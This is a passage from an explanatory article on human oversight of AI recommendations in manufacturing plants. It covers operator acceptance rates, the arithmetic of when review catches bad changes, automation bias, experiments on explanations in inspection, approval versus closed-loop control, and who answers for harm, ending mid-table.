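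Between 83% and 88% of players followed the human tip, and between 24% and 48% followed the algorithm's. But in the final round, 19% of those who received the algorithm's tip found the best possible solution, compared with fewer than 1% in each of the other groups. A manager who chose the tip with the higher acceptance rate would therefore have chosen the less effective one.

Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from 247 players who received the algorithm's tip. The most common difficulties were that the tip seemed counterintuitive, was hard to fit into a plan, or gave a bad result the first time. Some players ignored it at first and came back to it when their own approach failed, so advice that is refused early is not always wasted. First results can also mislead operators on a production line, because chance variation can make a good change look bad for several parts.

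A high acceptance rate can also mean that people have stopped checking. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right and save $100 each, and 200 are wrong and cost $500 each. Three operators handle them differently:

| Operator | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Acceptance rate | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each one | 720 | 40 | 76% | $52,000 saved |
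| Accepts everything | 800 | 200 | 100% | $20,000 lost |
| Refuses 24% at random | 608 | 152 | 76% | $15,200 lost |

A 95% acceptance target would push the first operator to behave more like the second. The first and third operators have the same acceptance rate, yet their results differ by $67,200. Appropriate reliance is a better target, as *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* argues. To measure it, the plant has to check afterwards whether the recommendations were right, at least for a sample of both accepted and refused ones.

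The acceptance rate is still useful as a warning. If it suddenly drops on one machine, something may have changed in the process, the model or the shift. If it climbs to nearly 100%, an engineer should check whether operators are still reading the recommendations.

### What the reasons for refusal reveal

Engineers can learn more from the reasons for refusal than from the number of refusals:

| Operator's reason | What engineers should check |
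|---|---|
| "It will mark the surface" | Whether the model covers surface defects |
| "We've just changed the resin" | Whether the system receives batch changes |
| "The sensor is wrong" | The sensor's calibration and recent readings |
| "There's no time" | Whether the change can wait for a planned stop |
| "I want to see if it's right" | What happened afterwards |

An operator may legitimately ignore a recommendation in order to test it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes an operator who ignores a warning to replace a pump because she has a spare ready and wants to see whether the prediction comes true. If the record shows only a refusal, engineers may mistake a deliberate test for distrust. They should also separately record recommendations that expired before anyone saw them.

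When operators repeatedly give the same reason for refusing recommendations, this can show that the system lacks a constraint. Suppose a system makes 400 recommendations to lower holding pressure in a month, and operators refuse 90 of them. In 60 of the refusals, they are moulding the same thick-walled part and say that lower pressure will leave dents. The system predicts only length, so engineers could give it a minimum pressure for that part. They should first test the proposed limit on the past recommendations. If it would have blocked 55 of the 60 refused changes and only four of the 310 accepted ones, it is probably well chosen, but if it would have blocked 150 of the accepted ones, it is too broad. Engineers also need to mould a few trial parts to confirm that lower pressure causes dents, because operators can share a mistaken belief.

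Boder recommends looking for such constraints before building the system. Engineers should ask several shift operators how they run the process by hand, which limits they watch, and what they do when they reach one.

### Remedies and their costs

Managers at IJmuiden reported that models worked better and met less resistance when operators helped develop them. One plant manager required data scientists to spend two days a week inside the steel plant. *Look* (2025) describes the German research project WIRKsam, which builds prototypes for workers to try in twelve workplace applications, including choosing process adjustments for an implantable medical textile. But early involvement takes operators away from production and doesn't help those who join later. People may also accept a system because they helped to build it, whether or not its advice is good. In Kawaguchi's experiment, a limited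 form of involvement increased use only slightly.

Operators may be more willing to use a recommendation if they can edit it. Sun and colleagues cite a 2018 article by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose title states that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. However, an edit can remove most of the benefit. If the operator of the moulding process with a mean of 50.03 mm lowers the pressure by 10 bar instead of the recommended 30, the mean falls only to 50.02 mm, and Cpk rises from 1.00 to 1.08 instead of 1.25. A small step may still be wise if the operator doubts the estimated effect and plans to measure the result before going further.

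In field data from a large retailer, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers improved sales planning forecasts by overriding the model when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. On a production line, this would favour giving operators more freedom to override recommendations for a new product than for one the plant has made for years, and less freedom where an override makes it easier to reach a shift target.

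Changing a rule has wider effects than editing one recommendation. Managers at the car maker Herrmann discusses worried that operators would alter the warning thresholds to reduce their own maintenance work, so they considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system. Operators objected that these users would be too far from the machines to know them well. Herrmann describes an alternative in which operators try a change provisionally, and a team of operators, foremen and specialists reviews past cases before making it permanent. The decision still draws on the operators' knowledge, but the process takes more of everyone's time.

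Plants can also require a reason for each refusal, which gives engineers the information they need to find missing constraints. But if accepting takes one tap and refusing takes a form, a busy operator will accept more bad advice. A short list of reasons with an optional comment reduces this effect, as does asking for a reason after a random sample of acceptances. Operators may also give safe answers if they expect managers to use the log to rate them. The labour-platform experiment suggests that making decisions visible could also discourage operators from accepting recommendations, so keeping a log may change what they decide.

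The most forceful remedy is a period of compulsory use. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* reports an experiment at an online education company whose sales workers underused a matching algorithm and often reserved it for poor leads (potential customers who were unlikely to buy). For three weeks, the company required some workers to use the algorithm and barred others from it. Compulsory use raised voluntary use by 15.8 percentage points in the following month. The workers also used the algorithm more on good leads, and the study attributes the change mainly to learning rather than habit.

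The workers had been judging the algorithm by biased evidence. Suppose good leads buy 20% of the time without the algorithm and 25% with it, while poor leads buy 4% of the time without it and 5% with it. A worker who uses it only on poor leads will compare 5% with 20% and conclude that it doesn't work. Operators can make the same mistake if they ask for a recommendation only when a machine is already producing scrap. Similarly, high pressure looked harmful because operators used it mostly on damp resin.

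Compulsory use is riskier in a factory, where a bad recommendation can fill a bin with scrap or damage a mould. Compulsion could also teach operators to stop checking, and it is unfair to hold them responsible for a change they were not allowed to refuse. A plant that tries it should first test the system in shadow mode, then limit the trial to small, reversible changes inside the approved window and let operators stop a change that is going wrong. Even then, operators will learn to value the advice only if it is good, and three weeks with a poor system would give them sound reasons to refuse it.

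## Whether human review catches wrong recommendations

A reviewer can err by accepting a harmful change or by refusing a helpful one. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) describe oversight as a signal detection task in which people try to pick out faulty outputs among sound ones. Both error rates matter, because a reviewer can catch every bad change by refusing everything.

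### When approval adds value

In a hypothetical set of 100 recommendations, 90 would each gain the plant one unit of value and 10 would each lose it five. The table compares accepting all of them, having a reviewer examine each one, and having a reviewer approve them almost by habit.

| | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 (100%) | 10 (100%) | 90 − 50 = 40 |
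| Careful reviewer | 72 (80%) | 4 (40%) | 72 − 20 = 52 |
| Habitual approver | 85.5 (95%) | 9.5 (95%) | 85.5 − 47.5 = 38 |

The careful reviewer gives up 18 units by refusing good changes but saves 30 by refusing bad ones. The habitual approver refuses good and bad changes at the same rate, which is no better than chance. With the habitual approver, the plant loses two units and still has to wait for every approval.

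Review beats accepting everything when

B × L × b > G × v × g

where B and G are the numbers of bad and good changes, L is the loss from a bad one, v is the gain from a good one, and b and g are the shares of each that the reviewer refuses. In this example, 50b must exceed 90g, so the reviewer has to refuse bad changes at more than 1.8 times the rate of good ones. The careful reviewer refuses them at three times the rate.

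Review also takes operators' time and delays good changes. The careful reviewer adds 12 units per 100 recommendations. If a unit is worth $100, that is $12 per recommendation, enough to pay for 18 minutes of an operator's time at $40 an hour. But if good changes lose more than a sixth of their value while they wait for approval, even careful review is worse than no review.

The same reviewer can make results worse when the system is more accurate. If only two recommendations in 100 are wrong, accepting everything yields 88 units and the careful reviewer yields 74.4. If each error loses 50 units instead of five, accepting everything loses two units overall and the careful reviewer gains 38.4. Reviewing a very accurate system is therefore worthwhile mainly when its rare mistakes cause large losses.

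Telling reviewers to be stricter or more lenient may achieve little. In the standard model of signal detection, a reviewer forms a noisy impression of how bad a change is and rejects the change if that impression exceeds a cutoff. The careful reviewer's cutoff is close to the best one, and moving it would raise the result from 52 to about 53 at most. Better information that doubled the average difference in the reviewer's impressions of good and bad changes would raise it to about 72.

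Plants should measure these error rates instead of assuming that review works. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on business software agents, treats the success rate of review as something to measure. It cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A plant could test its reviewers by mixing known-wrong recommendations into the review queue and blocking them from reaching the machine. Small tests give only a rough estimate, however. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%.

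In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum weigh the resources needed to test whether human oversight works against the simplicity of checklists, which may not work. A reviewer who approves recommendations out of habit would pass a checklist that asked only whether a trained person approves each change.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and outputs has little to check them against. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives an example from a dairy, where a fault makes the control system report that a milk container is empty. Operators who remember filling it recently can suspect that the alert is false. In a moulding plant, measuring a part by hand might reveal a dirty sensor, but rechecking the pressure curve won't.

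*OperAItor* (2026) describes a language-model agent for chemical plants that ranks possible faults, gives the evidence for and against each, and suggests checks an operator could make to tell them apart. The checks are useful because a wrong diagnosis can affect which actions the system considers. But the agent chooses from a fixed catalogue of faults, so a reviewer who makes only the suggested checks may miss a fault outside the catalogue.

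Reviewers may also lack the time to check every recommendation. If a system makes 20 recommendations an hour and each takes five minutes to check, one reviewer would need 100 minutes in every hour. The evidence on how time pressure affects over-reliance is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, notes that the effect may depend on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people working on an annotation task with AI suggestions corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

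Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that they know they may override the system, and that doing so not harm their careers when managers measure output. It also recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. An operator who may refuse a change but can't stop the line to investigate it is in roughly this position.

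### Over-reliance on good systems

Over-reliance means accepting wrong recommendations. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contradictory information too little. A more accurate system can make over-reliance worse because reviewers seldom find errors when they check it.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains this with a model in which workers weigh the effort of checking against the chance of a mistake. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the worker, and checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort equivalent to 0.2. If the system is right 75% of the time, the worker does better by checking (0.8 against 0.75), so every decision is correct. If accuracy rises to 85%, the worker does better by not checking (0.85 against 0.8), so 15% of decisions are wrong. Not checking is then sensible for the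 worker, but the plant bears most of the losses from the errors.

Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with a system that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. All three groups with AI did better on average than the group without it. But recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application and made better assessments than those with the 85% system. The difference in assessments was statistically significant on a scale that included the recruiters' confidence, but not when Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions. The advantage came mainly from experienced recruiters.

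This evidence only weakly supports giving operators a worse system on purpose, particularly in a factory, where the extra errors would produce scrap. But it suggests that a plant should measure reviewers' error rates again after improving a model, since the reviewers may have started to check less.

Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to over-rely on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without it all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine with it used paid online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing court cases caught most wrong recommendations but relied on some.

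### Loss of skill

An operator who stops choosing settings may gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad one. Useful review could then become harmful even if the system stayed the same. If the careful reviewer's refusal rate for bad changes fell from 60% to 30%, the net result would drop from 52 to 37, below the 40 the plant would get with no review.

After two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology providers, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) argue in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* that workers in industrial quality control may become too dependent on automation and lose the ability to question decisions and diagnose problems. It is a position paper, so it doesn't measure how quickly this happens or how much skill workers lose.

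Regular practice without the system is a reasonable precaution. For a sample of small, reversible changes, operators could choose a setting before seeing the recommendation. This takes extra time, and some of their choices will be worse than the system's, but it would also show whether their judgement is deteriorating.

### Explanations in an electronics factory

Explanations might help reviewers catch errors by showing what a prediction is based on. The best factory evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers, with an average of almost 14 years' experience, each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, or about ten seconds per image.

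Every worker saw a reference image of a good board and a quality score from 0 to 100. Senoner and colleagues randomly chose some workers to also receive a heatmap of the areas where the model suspected a defect. The others received a "black box" score with no explanation. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of good boards judged correctly and the share of defective boards judged correctly.

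| | Model alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Correct predictions followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The heatmap improved both halves of the review without slowing the workers down. Both groups took about five seconds per image. The model's results imply that it made five errors in 200 images, missing two of the 28 defective boards and flagging three good ones. Workers who saw only the score made about 13 errors each, mostly by overruling correct predictions, while those with the heatmap made about three. Human review without the heatmap therefore led to more errors than using the model alone, even though the workers without it caught most of the model's mistakes.

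Workers with the heatmap missed about two defective boards each, the same number as the model, but they did better overall because they rejected fewer good boards. The figures for wrong predictions are less certain because they come from only about five images. Defects were also more common than in normal work, at 14% of the images, and workers who rarely see a defect may be less alert.

In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. The heatmap explaining the model's predictions raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. This improvement came from radiologists following more of the correct predictions; they overruled 50.8% of the wrong ones with the heatmap, compared with 57.7% for those without it. An explanation can therefore improve overall results even when people catch fewer of the model's errors.

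### When the highlight is in the wrong place

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested what happens when an explanation is wrong. They ran two simulated chocolate-factory experiments, each with 30 people from a university's participant pool. The images showed a mould holding 81 chocolate bars. Participants read whether the system had judged the chocolate faulty, then had five seconds to decide for themselves. In half of these trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

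Müller and colleagues simulated the system so that they could control its mistakes. In 10% of trials, the system correctly reported a fault but drew the box around an intact bar elsewhere in the mould. The second experiment used only fractures, the hardest fault to see. The table shows the percentage of participants' decisions that were wrong.

| Chocolate and system's report | Experiment 1: no box | Experiment 1: box | Experiment 2: no box | Experiment 2: box |
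|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty; fault reported, box correct | 19.3 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| Faulty; fault reported, box misplaced | 17.2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
| Faulty; no fault reported | 23.3 | 25.9 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
| Intact; no fault reported | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Intact; fault reported | 7.9 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |

Only the differences in the top two rows were statistically significant. Because most boxes were correct, highlighting lowered the overall error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. But a misplaced box nearly doubled the errors in the second experiment. Participants would have been right in these trials if they had accepted the system's report, but many looked at the box, saw intact chocolate and decided that the whole mould was fine. Eye tracking supports this explanation, since participants looked at the real fault in 54%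 of these trials, compared with 75% when there was no box.

The participants were not factory workers, and the experimenters chose how often the box was wrong, so the percentages don't predict a plant's results. But the experiments show that a correct prediction with a wrong explanation can mislead a reviewer. Besides testing how often its predictions are right, a plant should therefore test how often its explanations point to the real fault, particularly for the most dangerous defects.

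### Explanations that a reviewer can correct

A concept bottleneck model first identifies features that people can understand, then bases its prediction only on those features. A reviewer can correct a feature and see whether the prediction changes. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in two studies with a total of 705 people recruited online. Participants had to identify fraudulent emails in one study, using features such as time pressure, and tell two species of sparrow apart in the other, using features such as a striped chest.

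Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Their accuracy depended on the help they received:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and features | 83% | 82% |
| Features that people could correct | 83% | 83% |

The small differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. But about a third of the people who could correct features never did. Those who did had 86% accuracy on the sparrows, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the prediction. This may be partly because more motivated people were more likely to make corrections, although the same comparison showed no benefit for emails. Bogani and colleagues conclude that such models help most when the task feels difficult, the features are easy to identify and people actively use them.

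This approach could suit process recommendations because it lets an operator check the premises of a change before its result is known. If a recommendation assumes that the resin is dry and the mould is at its normal temperature, the operator can check both. Neither study shows that this would work in a plant, and true premises can still lead to a wrong setting.

### How to tell judgement from habit

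An operator who never lowers the holding pressure will reject every wrong recommendation to lower it without evaluating any of them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used measures that can't detect this, because they record only whether people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice.

Another ten studies had people decide before they saw the advice, so researchers could count how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. The other two studies looked at whether the technology's influence was helpful or harmful. Because the studies used different measures, their results are hard to compare.

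Across the 22 studies, making people think before accepting advice and giving them a second opinion tended to improve reliance. Common kinds of explanation and displays of the model's uncertainty had no clear effect. But 20 of the studies used novices and seven used simulated AI, so they provide little evidence about an operator with years of experience on one machine.

### Judging a setting is harder than judging an image

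In the inspection experiments, a heatmap showed workers which part of the image to check, and they could judge the AI's answer by looking there. An explanation of a recommended holding pressure might list melt temperature as the largest contributor to the prediction, but the operator can't tell from the melt temperature whether the new pressure will work.

The result of a changed setting also comes late. If parts need four hours to cool and settle before someone measures them, a machine with a 30-second cycle makes 480 more in the meantime. Even then, chance variation can hide the effect in a single measurement. If the operator refuses the change, nobody finds out what it would have done. People who review settings therefore get much less practice than inspectors at telling good advice from bad.

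*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) studied work in a chemical control room, which is closer to industrial quality control. Its preliminary results suggest that recommendations reduced operators' workload and made them more aware of the situation. Neither result shows whether operators would catch a wrong recommendation, and a lower workload could mean they were checking less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a wider gap in oversight research, which consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

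### Approval of each change or a closed loop within limits

Some engineers would have a person approve every change. Others would let the system make changes by itself within tight limits, while people supervise the limits and handle exceptions. The better arrangement depends on how quickly decisions must be made, whether the plant can reverse them, and how serious a mistake would be.

Requiring human approval is most worthwhile when changes are infrequent, hard to reverse and expensive to get wrong, such as spraying another layer of phosphor on a valuable batch of LED panels. Suppose 1% of such changes are wrong and each mistake costs $20,000. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong changes prevents an average loss of $120 per recommendation. If the reviewer also refuses 20% of the good changes, worth $100 each, that loses about $20 per recommendation. The remaining $100 covers two hours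 of an engineer's time at $50 an hour. The reviewer may also know about a dirty sensor or a new batch of resin, which fixed limits would not detect.

A closed loop makes more sense when changes are frequent, small and easy to undo. A machine with a 30-second cycle makes 960 parts in an eight-hour shift. If a controller adjusts the pressure after each part, five-second approvals would take 80 minutes of the shift, and no one could check a sensor in five seconds. If the process drifts before someone approves a correction, the correction may no longer fit.

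Tight limits on a controller's adjustments reduce the harm from changes that nobody reviews. Suppose the moulding process is centred and the controller can move the pressure by up to 20 bar in either direction. At 0.001 mm per bar, the average length can shift by at most 0.02 mm. Even if the controller stayed at the edge of this range for a whole shift, the expected number of extra parts outside the length specification would be less than 0.5. It would be about three if the true effect of pressure were twice as large. Engineers would still have to mould trial parts at both ends of the range to check for other defects, but they could then review the limits carefully once instead of reviewing thousands of individual changes.

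Supporters of approval can reply that supervising exceptions is also difficult. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. An operator who rarely intervenes may also be out of practice when an exception occurs. Oversight also depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues about public services.

In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, suppose the system sends 30 to the careful reviewer, including eight of the ten bad ones, and carries out the rest. The net result is 59.6 units, compared with 52 from reviewing everything, for less than a third of the work. If the system selects the 30 at random, the net result is only 43.6. Supervision by exception therefore works well only if the system can identify which of its recommendations are likely to be wrong, and a sensor fault may cause it to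 assign high confidence to a wrong recommendation.

Supporters of a closed loop can reply that approving every change is no safeguard if the approver has stopped checking. *READY or Not* warns that compulsory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), considers human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. This standard applies equally to a person who approves changes and one who supervises limits.

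None of the experiments described here compared the two arrangements on a production line. Based on the arithmetic, choosing between them for each type of change looks better than making one choice for the whole plant. For example, the controller could adjust holding pressure within 20 bar by itself, an operator could approve larger changes inside the approved window, and a process engineer could decide whether to move the limits. Gaube and colleagues similarly recommend combining real-time oversight of single outputs with longer-term oversight of the system.

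A plant that is unsure whether its reviewers catch wrong recommendations can start by requiring approval for every change, then test a sample of the refused changes under controlled conditions. If the refused changes work as well as the accepted ones, approval is only adding delay. The plant should then give reviewers better information or, if the changes are small and reversible, let the controller make them within limits.

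## Who answers for a change that has been carried out

Suppose the plant that moulds the 50.03 mm part runs a system in advisory mode. At two in the morning, the system recommends lowering the holding pressure from 420 to 390 bar. The new pressure is inside the approved window of 380 to 440 bar and every automatic check passes, so the operator accepts the change. By the end of the shift, the average length is 50.00 mm and Cpk has risen from 1.00 to 1.25. A week later, the customer reports that some parts break under loads below the required 50 newtons.

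The plant finds that the resin is part of the cause. Two months earlier, it had switched to a grade containing recycled plastic, which is strong enough at 420 bar but forms small voids at 390. At one part every 30 seconds, the plant has made about 20,000 suspect parts in the week. The pressure change prevented about 24 of them from falling outside the length specification.

### What each person knew

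| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Parts were too long, and every check had passed | Refused, or asked for a strength test |
| Process engineer | The trials behind the window had used the old resin | Repeated the trials or narrowed the window |
| Quality manager | The plant tested strength only once a month | Required a strength test after every pressure change |
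| Data team | The model predicted only length | Put a warning on the operator's screen |
| Software supplier | Another plant had reported weak parts after a similar change | Passed on the report |
| Production manager | The output target left no time for extra tests | Allowed time for them |

The operator had the least reason to expect weak parts, but took the only action that appears in the machine's log.

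A strength test soon after the change would have been the cheapest way to limit the damage. At $2 each, scrapping the 480 parts made during a four-hour wait for the result would cost $960, compared with about $40,000 for the week's production. Even without the benefit of hindsight, a $100 test would pay for itself if more than about one change in 400 had a hidden effect this expensive.

### Cause, blame and duty

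An investigation can easily end up equally blaming everyone who contributed to the weak parts. To prevent this, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of responsibility, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A person can cause an outcome, have a duty that comes with their role, be legally liable, or be morally responsible. Legal liability depends on statutes and contracts, but the other three matter in any internal investigation.

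Porter and colleagues suggest treating something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Weak parts reached the customer because the pressure was low, the resin was new and nobody tested strength before shipping. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the customer would have received good parts. The operator's acceptance, the outdated window and the missing test were therefore all causes.

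A person is to blame for a result only if they could have acted differently, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or of the care people generally expect. The operator could have refused the change but had no reason to foresee weak parts. The process engineer knew about the new resin and could have foreseen that the old trials might no longer apply. The engineer is therefore a better candidate for blame, though perhaps not a strong one if nobody had assigned them to recheck the window.

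*What's my role?* (2024) lists three ways duties fail: nobody assigns them, more than one person has them, or nobody communicates them. All three could have happened here. No procedure required anyone to recheck the window after a resin change. The quality manager and the data team were both supposed to follow up on changes, and each relied on the other to do it. The data team never told the operators that the model did not account for strength.

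Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to the situation, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. A production manager who tells an operator to check every recommendation carefully and also to meet a target that leaves no time for checking has given the operator two conflicting duties.

### The duty to explain

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener argues that the driver owes the family an account of what happened, and that walking away because it was only bad luck would be disrespectful.

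Other philosophers disagree. Kiener cites David Shoemaker, who thinks the driver is not answerable because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. A plant can adopt the practice without settling this dispute, because it needs the explanation anyway. The operator can report what the screen showed and why the change seemed reasonable, and the engineer can explain why the window stayed the same after the resin changed.

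People explain themselves less openly if they expect punishment. Porter and colleagues mention that NHS England advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues prefer to keep the word and make clear that someone who causes harm is not necessarily to blame. In a plant, this means establishing what happened before discussing discipline.

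### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that when a learning machine causes harm, perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. An ordinary machine comes with a manual describing what it will do. The operator is responsible for how they use the machine if it behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

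A machine that keeps learning breaks this arrangement because it changes its own rules during use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its settings after installation, and the people in the building had no control over it. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover everything they do.

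He considers having an expert verify and take responsibility for each output, but rejects this for his example of automated cancer diagnosis because the machine is meant for places with no expert. A factory in advisory mode does have someone to review the output. But the operator in the weak-parts case could check only the length, so making that person responsible for strength would fill the responsibility gap in name only.

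The argument also fits this case imperfectly because the model didn't change during the week. The data team knew what it left out, and the process engineer knew that the window was old. The knowledge needed to prevent the harm existed, but the person who made the decision didn't have it. A closed loop that keeps learning is closer to Matthias's lift, although somebody still decides to let it learn and sets its limits.

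Matthias also rejects statistical guarantees, such as 97% of lifts performing close to their best, because they don't rule out individual errors. One reply is that a moulding plant can't predict which part will be too long, but it can estimate how many will be, choose an acceptable rate and answer for that choice. It can do the same for a model's errors if it has measured them, but in this case nobody had measured how the model's recommendations affected strength.

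### Replies that deny the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap, so he opposes both those who want to restrict AI because of it and those who want to bridge it. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* attributes to List a different view, that AI systems themselves might bear responsibility as organisations do. Porter and colleagues reject this because AI systems can't choose to act otherwise. Holding an AI system responsible would also be of little use to the plant, since the system can't compensate the customer.

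Kiener argues that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. In one of his examples, a self-driving car's software mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds the car up. The owner has fitted tyres with less grip on wet surfaces, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so both the engineer and the owner have to answer for it, and neither is excused by the other's contribution.

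This describes the weak-parts case better than a gap does, but Kiener points out that holding everyone answerable may be unworkable, while picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone can volunteer to take responsibility, which permits others to demand answers from that person. A plant can arrange this in advance. The quality manager might agree to answer to the customer for every shipment, while the others explain their own decisions internally. This would not necessarily mean that the quality manager was at fault.

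Sometimes an investigation finds that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Matthias notes that society shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. A plant could similarly charge the loss to the budget for the AI system instead of to the night shift's scrap figures. *Find the Gap* argues for moving from blaming people for past events to helping them act more responsibly in future. For the plant, that means fixing the procedures that kept the engineer's knowledge from the operator.

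### Why the operator may get the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the pumps that could have cooled the reactor. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed mainly human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes,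 but managers had also left the reactor running for weeks with a pipe that kept clogging.

Elish's other main example is the Air France plane that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the plane. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot that hands over control in the specified way has worked correctly, so only the pilots' actions could count as a failure.

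The same thing could happen with the weak parts. The model predicted that the length would fall to 50.00 mm, and it did. The change would count as a success in a report on the model's accuracy, leaving the operator's approval as the only visible mistake.

Elish doesn't claim that operators are blamed every time an automated system fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed a computer error rather than the technicians. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of blame just after a well-publicised accident. A plant manager should therefore be wary of naming a culprit on the day a customer complains.

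Her evidence is a few accidents and how people described them, mostly in the American press, so it doesn't show how often operators get unfair blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested a related effect in four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team's harmful mistake in bank lending, with no clear sign of who was at fault. They gave the human employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. The effect appeared even when participants imagined being that employee, so an operator might accept too much blame without any pressure from a manager.

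People do sometimes blame the AI, but that blame may later move to a person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in invented cases such as a data loss. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. They then learned that it can't legally be at fault and had to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to its user or the victim in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the method of calculation. Neither set of experiments involved factories, but an incident form with space for only one person's name could have a similar effect.

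*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse blamed for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation. Porter and colleagues report a proposal that hospitals use only AI tools that present information without recommending treatment, at least for now. A plant could similarly show the predicted length at each pressure and let the operator choose. This might encourage more thought, but it would also make the operator look even more like the only person responsible for the change.

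### Assigning duties before anything goes wrong

Each duty needs an owner who has the authority to carry it out. One workable arrangement for the moulding plant is:

| Duty | Owner | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
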